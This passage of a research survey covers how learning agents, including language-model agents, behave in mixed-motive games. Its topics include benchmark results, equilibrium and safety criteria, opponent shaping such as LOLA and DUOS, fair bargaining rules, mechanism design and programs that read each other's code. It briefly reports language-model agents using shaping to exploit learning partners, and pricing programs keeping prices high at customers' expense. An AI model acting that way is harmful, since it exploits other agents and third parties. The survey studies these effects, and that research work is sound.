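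Some agents had moderate success in negotiation. They struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm, for instance by getting people to stick to a joint plan. The contest had no matching zero-sum or common-payoff versions, so we can't tell whether agents failed because they misunderstood their partners or because they lacked persuasive skill. An agent may understand that a stubborn worker wants to stay out of a strike and still fail to change his mind. The contest was also limited to models available in 2024, which are old by now.

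### The same models in friendly and hostile games

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by having the same language models play against their own copies in games ranging from common-interest to zero-sum. In common-interest games, copies tended to choose the same obvious action, which brought them closer to the best joint result. In games that reward players for choosing different actions, this tendency hurt them, and several models that ran on local computers had sharply negative scores.

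Suppose two copies of an agent choose independently between A and B, and each picks A 90% of the time. They choose the same option with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% and different options 18% of the time. If each flipped a fair coin instead, both figures would be 50%. The shared bias helps when the copies need to match, like two friends trying to meet at a station, but hurts when they need to differ, like two people trying to pass in a narrow corridor who keep stepping to the same side.

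Knowing that the other player was a copy didn't solve this problem, because the models still had no way to decide who should do what. Models that succeeded with one copy also didn't reliably succeed in larger teams. Two fairly small models, Gemma 4 e4B and DeepSeek-R1 14B, led nearly every type of game with two actions, including the zero-sum type, so doing best in friendly games didn't mean doing worse in hostile ones. Tests against copies can't show how these models would do with a different model or a person.

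Similar behaviour can do harm when agents share a limited resource. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that stronger models can make the collective outcome worse when resources are scarce, and relates this to earlier evidence that agents with similar training can develop correlated strategies. Suppose ten agents share a power line that can serve five at once and fails if more use it. If each decides by its own coin flip, the line fails 38% of the time and serves 2.5 agents on average. If all ten reason identically and act on the same coin flip, either all of them use the line or none does, so it never serves anyone.

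*M3-BENCH* (2026) tests larger models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1, in six mixed-interest games. Only the first of its three measures also applies to fixed rules like tit for tat. On that measure, GPT-5.1 scored higher than the human participants in every game, including 97 to 91 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 91 to 82 in Chicken. Tit for tat scored 79 and 71 in those two games.

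The models ranked differently in different games. In the Inspection game, where an inspector tries to catch a worker who may be shirking, Grok 4.1 scored 94 and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 83. In the Battle of the Sexes, where two people want to go out together but prefer different events, Kimi scored 91 and Grok scored 85. A model's rank in one kind of game is therefore a poor guide to its rank in another. These models date from 2025, and the models that have since replaced them may score differently.

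### Why do language-model agents behave as they do?

The wording of the task matters. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) tested models in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, a tenth of those payoffs, and ten times those payoffs. Scaling the payoffs changes neither the equilibria nor how patient players must be to cooperate, yet GPT-4o became more selfish as the payoffs shrank. Models that did better than others in English often did worse in Vietnamese, although the game was the same.

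A wrong belief about whether the other player is a friend or an enemy can't explain this unless the belief changes with the language. Each agent in these games was also told to be either cooperative or selfish, so the results don't show how the models would act without such a role. Wording also mattered for the language-model pricing agents described earlier. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* cites findings that wording can affect behaviour as much as the choice of model. It also cites findings that cooperation depends on incentives and declines near the end of a game, so the models react to payoffs as well as to wording.

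Limited skill was a more convincing explanation a few years ago. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites GameBench, a 2024 set of nine games in which GPT-4 did not reach human level even in zero-sum games. A model that plays badly against an enemy may also play badly in a mixed game for reasons unrelated to how it sees the other player. The scores in *M3-BENCH* make this explanation less likely for newer models in small, well-known games. But textbooks discuss the Prisoner's Dilemma at length, so a model may know the standard advice but be unable to apply it in an unfamiliar dispute. Lack of skill could still explain the difficulties with persuasion and norms in the Concordia contest.

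Copies of a model could agree on an obvious choice because they imitate human text, since people look for focal points too. But two copies also share all their training, which would make them agree even on a choice that no human would find obvious. Pairing models from different companies would help separate these explanations. Such models should still match fairly often if agreement comes from human conventions, but much less if it comes from being copies.

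The evidence that a wrong model of the other side causes failures is much stronger for programs trained by self-play than for language models. Two DORA programs trained in the same way failed when paired with each other, and agents trained on shared rewards did well until they met players who did not cooperate. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* is a reason for caution in applying this explanation to language models, because two of them could know exactly whom they were facing and still make the same move.

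## What should an agent aim for if no policy is simply optimal?

A lone agent in an MDP has a clear aim, because the problem has one value and at least one policy achieves it. With mixed interests, the best policy depends on who the others are and how they react, so a designer first has to decide what would count as success. Shoham and colleagues complained in 2006 that researchers often left this decision unstated, which made their results hard to compare. They found five different questions behind the work on learning with several agents:

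- Computational: can a learning rule find a property of the game, such as an equilibrium?
- Descriptive: how do people, animals or organisations learn from each other?
- Normative: which learning rules are in equilibrium, so that nobody gains by switching to another rule?
- Prescriptive and cooperative: how should a designer who controls every agent make them learn to work as a team?
- Prescriptive and non-cooperative: how should one agent learn if it is to earn a high payoff among agents that other people designed?

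An algorithm that works well for one of these questions can be useless for another. George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951 as a way to compute equilibria of zero-sum games. Its success in computing them doesn't show that people learn this way, or that anyone should.

Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, replied that game theory covers only part of the field. In simulated robot soccer, each player has 10 teammates and 11 opponents and makes a decision ten times a second with incomplete information. This is formally a game, but the methods of the time could not find its equilibrium. Stone's own players learned some skills, such as where to pass, without a model of what their opponents would do. Programs such as DeepNash have since applied equilibrium ideas to enormous games, so size alone is a weaker objection now. Stone also thought that single-agent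 methods could be a useful first attempt. This view is supported by the Diplomacy program that treated people as a fixed process and still scored 23% against them.

Tuyls and Parsons (2007), in *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, objected to separating the two prescriptive questions so sharply. They gave the example of parents who each want to get their own children to school quickly, and who share the driving because it saves each of them time, although nobody has told them to act as a team. Agents like these cooperate with some of their neighbours, compete with others, and change partners as their goals change, so the two questions become one.

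### Playing an equilibrium

The oldest proposed aim is to play a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, this guarantees the agent at least the value of the game against any opponent. In a mixed-motive game, it guarantees only that the agent can't gain by deviating while the others play the same equilibrium. In Chicken, for example, two drivers can crash if each follows the equilibrium in which the other swerves.

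Shoham and colleagues also doubted that players in complex games could find an equilibrium. A strategy for a repeated game has to give an action for every possible history of play. In five rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can face 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 histories, so she has 2³⁴¹ deterministic strategies, or more than 10¹⁰².

Shoham and colleagues' other example, given partly in jest, was the 2005 world championship in rock-paper-scissors, which had 495 entrants. Someone who throws at random has an even chance in every match, and so a 1 in 512 chance of winning nine in a row. The winner said he read his opponents' minds. Shoham and colleagues still thought equilibria informative when a game is simple and played many times by the same players, and they acknowledged that approximate equilibria had helped in poker.

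Tuyls and Parsons defended equilibrium as a prediction of where agents end up. If agents in a large population gradually switch to whatever earns more than average, any state that the population settles in and returns to after every small disturbance is a Nash equilibrium. But that state may be bad for the agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they all end up defecting. Garrido-Merchán adds that noisy independent learners tend to select the safer equilibrium over the better one. In the stag hunt from the first section, hunting stag pays 4 with a partner and 1 alone, while hunting hare always pays 3. A hunter who thinks her partner equally likely to hunt either animal expects (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5 from stag, which is less than she gets from hare. Such learners would therefore drift towards hare, even though each would get 4 if both hunted stag.

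### Doing well against likely opponents

Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, started from the payoff an agent should earn, whatever strategy it uses to get there. The designer names a class of opponents that the agent is likely to meet. For two-player repeated games, the agent must then meet three requirements, each to within a small margin:

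- Targeted optimality: against an opponent in the class, it earns as much as a best response would.
- Safety: against any other opponent, it earns at least its security level.
- Auto-compatibility: two copies reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, meaning that no other outcome would be better for one without being worse for the other.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, if the class of opponents includes tit for tat, the agent must average about 3 against tit for tat and at least about 1 against any other opponent. An algorithm with low external regret would average about 1 in either case.

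The requirements apply only after a learning period, because an early mistake, such as defecting against grim trigger, can have permanent effects. After that period, the agent only has to do as well as its earlier moves still allow.

They built an algorithm for the class of opponents that use the same mix of actions in every round. It starts with a signal, playing one action for a set number of rounds and then another for equally long. An opponent who flips a coin between two actions would produce a given 20-round signal by chance about once in a million games. The algorithm then does one of three things:

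1. If the other player gave the same signal, the two coordinate on the plan with the highest total payoff that gives each at least its security level.
2. If the other player seems to use a fixed mix, the algorithm plays a best response.
3. Otherwise, it plays the strategy that secures its guaranteed payoff.

The guarantees depend heavily on the chosen class of opponents. Tit for tat doesn't use a fixed mix of actions, so this version guarantees a payoff of only 1 against it. Powers and colleagues designed other versions for opponents who react to a limited number of past rounds.

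A safe agent can also be easy to exploit. In Chicken, an opponent who knows the agent insists on its security level of 2 can go straight every time and collect 7, because the agent then has to swerve to get its 2. Two copies of the algorithm would average 6 each, so either designer would gain by sending a program that always goes straight. Powers and colleagues concluded that two safe algorithms can never be in equilibrium with each other in this game. An agent can therefore meet their criterion and still fail the normative test of Shoham and colleagues.

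### Shaping how others learn

An agent that expects the others to keep learning can try to influence what they learn. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, turned this idea into a learning rule called LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁ while θ₂ stays fixed. LOLA adds a second term:

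change in θ₁ = δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

δ is the agent's step size, and η is the step size it assumes for the other. The factor ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much the agent gains when the other's policy shifts. The last factor measures how a change in the agent's policy alters the direction the other learns in.

The Up and Down game shows the effect. If the row player plays Up with probability p and the column player plays Right with probability q, their payoffs are V₁ = 2 + 2q − p and V₂ = 1 − p − q + 3pq. An ordinary learner in the row player's position considers only the direct effect of raising p, which lowers her payoff at a rate of 1, so she moves towards Down. For LOLA, the second term adds η × 2 × 3, so p changes by δ(6η − 1). If η is above 1/6, she moves towards Up, the dominated action, because it teaches him to play Right. If he learns more slowly than she assumes,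 she loses payoff by playing Up and gets little in return.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the other player got −3. Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners ended up averaging −1.98 per round, close to the −2 they would get by always defecting. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents played tit for tat with 81.0% probability, compared with 20.8% for the ordinary learners.

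When a LOLA agent played an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent scored −1.28 and the learner scored −1.54. Both did better than two ordinary learners playing each other, but the LOLA agent gained more. An agent that assumed its opponent was using LOLA, and looked one level further ahead, gained nothing extra.

The basic method requires access to the other agent's payoffs and the parameters of its policy. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating the policy from the other agent's moves. They tested both versions in a game where agents collect coloured coins and hurt each other by taking the wrong colour. About 80% of the coins agents took were their own colour when they had full access, compared with about 60% when they had to estimate the policy.

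*COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA is inconsistent when two LOLA agents meet, because each assumes the other is an ordinary learner that won't try to shape it in return. This mistaken assumption can push them away from a stable solution they have already reached. According to *LOQA* (2024), one remedy blends LOLA with a more stable update that has strong convergence guarantees.

Another successor, Advantage Alignment, changes how an agent scores its own actions. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula, which adds a term for how much better or worse than expected an action is for the other agents. The term's weight depends on how earlier moves turned out for the agent itself. The term favours actions that help the others if those moves went better than expected, and actions that hurt them if they went worse. The method resembles tit for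 tat but works with many agents and continuous actions.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer search to find a learning rule instead of deriving one by hand. Once trained, the resulting program, DUOS, uses only its own payoffs and the moves it sees. After 50 matches of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an ordinary learner cooperated with DUOS in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16.4%. When DUOS instead played its final policy unchanged from the first match, the learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds, so the cooperation came from how DUOS kept changing its play and not from its final policy alone. Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds.

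Shaping can produce cooperation or exploitation, depending on the other agent. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language-model agents can use shaping to exploit learning partners. In matching pennies, where equilibrium play averages 0, the shaping agents averaged 0.98 per round. Partners that began by defecting needed a longer period of cooperation before the shaper could exploit them.

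In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) trained sequence models, the type of network behind language models, with many different partners. The models learned to adapt to a new partner within a single game, which also made them open to extortion. When both sides could extort each other, the mutual pressure led them to learn to cooperate.

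Stone noted in 2007 that teaching assumes the other side is learning, and that two bullies in Chicken would be a problem. Lee and colleagues saw this with their own program, DUOS. Two earlier shaping methods, M-FOS and SHAPER, always went straight in Chicken, and DUOS did not yield either, so they mostly crashed. The newer methods are also hard to compare. Lee and colleagues left LOQA and Advantage Alignment out of their tournament because neither passed their reproduction tests.

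### Dividing the gains fairly

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma has an obvious form, because one outcome treats both players alike and gives them the highest total. In many other situations, everyone prefers an agreement to none, but they disagree about which agreement is fair. Suppose two firms share a machine that can run for 14 hours a day. An hour's use earns the first firm £10 and the second £4. If they can't agree, the machine stands idle. Three simple rules divide the day as follows:

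| Rule | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total earnings | 14 hours, £140 | 0 hours, £0 |
| Highest product of earnings | 7 hours, £70 | 7 hours, £28 |
| Equal earnings | 4 hours, £40 | 10 hours, £40 |

In 1950 John Nash proposed maximising the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a deal. He proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The result must be Pareto efficient, it must treat players in identical positions alike, and it mustn't change if someone measures payoffs in different units or removes an option that nobody chose. The condition about units matters for artificial agents because their reward scales are often arbitrary. Rules based on totals or equal earnings need a common scale, as the coco value does.

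Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected the condition about unchosen options in 1975. Suppose the first firm can't use the machine for more than 7 hours. Nash's rule still gives each firm 7 hours, which is the most the first firm could get but only half of what the second could. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives each side the same share of its own maximum. Each firm would get two-thirds, which is 4 hours and 40 minutes for the first and 9 hours and 20 minutes for the second.

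Two agents that each follow a reasonable rule can therefore fail to agree. If the first firm's agent insists on equal hours and the second's on equal earnings, they claim 7 + 10 = 17 hours of a 14-hour day, and the machine stands idle. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Julian Stastny and colleagues argued that researchers had mostly tested cooperation in games with one obviously cooperative outcome, and showed that methods designed to produce cooperation can fail when several outcomes could be considered fair.

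Their remedy was to build agents that can follow more than one norm. This helped in their experiments, but it can't solve the problem completely. If the first firm's agent accepts equal earnings to avoid a breakdown, it gets £40 instead of nothing. But once the second firm knows this, it has a reason to insist on equal earnings, whatever it thinks is fair. An agent that never gives way can't be exploited like this, but it will sometimes fail to reach a deal. The algorithm of Powers and colleagues avoids disagreement only because both copies use the same rule, which is to choose the highest total. In this example, that rule would give the first firm the machine all day.

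### Changing the game

A designer who controls the rules can look for a game in which self-interested agents do well without solving any of these problems, which economists call mechanism design. If an operator fines each player 2 for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects gets 4 − 2 = 2 instead of 3 when the other cooperates, and 1 − 2 = −1 instead of 0 when the other defects. Cooperating is then the dominant action, so self-interested players cooperate and never pay the fine.

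Small differences in the rules can change which strategies survive. Tuyls and Parsons describe an analysis of two auctions in which traders chose among a few bidding strategies, including one that imitated people and one designed for software. The traders started evenly divided between these two and gradually switched to whichever earned more. They all ended up using the software strategy in the auction that matched buyers and sellers only at set times, and the strategy that imitated people in the auction that matched them continuously. The result depends on the assumption that traders never invent a new strategy.

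This assumption is also a general weakness of mechanism design. Stone cites the American radio spectrum auctions, often presented as a triumph of game theory. Their designers had to simplify the problem, and bidders repeatedly found ways to exploit the rules. A designer also needs the authority to impose rules and a way to see who breaks them. Neither exists when two agents from different companies meet on the open internet.

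### Programs that read each other's code

Two people can also each choose a program to act for them, instead of choosing an action, and let the programs read each other's code before acting. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe how this can make cooperation an equilibrium even in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The simplest such program tests whether it faces a copy:

1. Compare the other program's text with this program's own text.
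2. If they are identical, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

If both people submit this program, both programs cooperate and each person gets 3. If one person submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the person who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so the programs are in equilibrium. Unlike the argument from evidential decision theory, this one doesn't require either person to believe that her choice is evidence of the other's. Each can treat the other's program as fixed.

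But the test fails if the texts differ even by an extra space. Two charities that both want to cooperate would defect if each had written its own version, or if one version also contained code for that charity's work.

Oesterheld proposed a more robust program in 2019. It works as follows:

1. With a probability of 1%, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, run the other program, giving it this program's code to read, and copy what it does.

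When two of these programs meet, the first usually runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on. This chain would never end if each program didn't have a 1% chance of cooperating without running the other. With that chance, it ends after 100 levels on average. The last program cooperates, and each program above it copies the one below, so the first program cooperates too.

Suppose a different program plays against this one and cooperates with probability c. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability 0.01 + 0.99c, and the other program earns an average of

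1 + 3 × (0.01 + 0.99c) − c = 1.03 + 1.97c.

This is highest at c = 1, where it equals 3, so the best reply is to cooperate every time. Only the other program's behavior matters, not its text. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program gets 0.99, just below its security level of 1.

This approach can fail if the simulation doesn't finish. If a computer stops after 50 levels, about 61% of the chains will still be running, and the outcome depends on what the program does by default. Raising the probability in the first step from 1% to 10% reduces that share to 0.5%, but means losing 0.1 against a program that always defects. The simulation would also stall if a program got stuck for some other reason. Both people also need proof that the code they read is the code that will run.

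Letting programs read each other's code doesn't settle which equilibrium to choose either. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium. With the shared machine, copying the other side doesn't determine how to split the day. Conitzer and Oesterheld, who point out that human designers do the reasoning in all these results, would like a learning system that could discover such a program itself.

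### Choosing a measure that fits the aim

Each aim suggests its own way of testing an agent, and the tests can disagree. The next table compares three strategies over 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with all figures per round:

| Measure | Always defect | Always cooperate | Tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most a player could gain by deviating when facing this strategy | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Payoff against always defect | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
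| Payoff against tit for tat | 1.03 | 3 | 3 |
| Joint payoff of two copies | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The first row gives the gain from playing a best response instead of copying the other player's strategy, so it measures how far two copies of that strategy are from equilibrium. Always defecting gets a perfect score of zero. Distance from a best response is the right test in a zero-sum game, because it measures how much an enemy could win. In a mixed game, a score of zero means only that the outcome is stable, and it may be the worst stable outcome.

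The natural measure for an agent that will meet strangers is its average return with unfamiliar partners, as in Melting Pot. The result depends on who those partners are. Tit for tat earns far more than always defecting if half the partners play tit for tat and half always defect. But if two-thirds always cooperate and the rest play tit for tat, always defecting averages 3.01 and tit for tat averages 3.

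The test should also measure how much an agent earns rather than whether it beats its partner. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, DUOS had the highest average in the Prisoner's Dilemma although it earned less than its opponent in six of eight pairings. In the stag hunt, it earned more than every opponent but came fifth, because a hunter can only outearn her partner by hunting hare while the partner hunts stag. Its rank in Chicken rose from third to first when SHAPER was left out. Shoham and colleagues recommended combining formal guarantees with tests across many games, and a varied set of opponents is just as important.

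Joint welfare suits a designer who is responsible for everyone in the system. It is usually the sum of all payoffs, so the payoffs must be on a common scale, and a high total can hide an unequal division. For example, the rule that gives the first firm the machine all day has the highest joint welfare of the three. Joint welfare also leaves out anyone who isn't a player in the game, such as the customers of two pricing programs that keep prices high.
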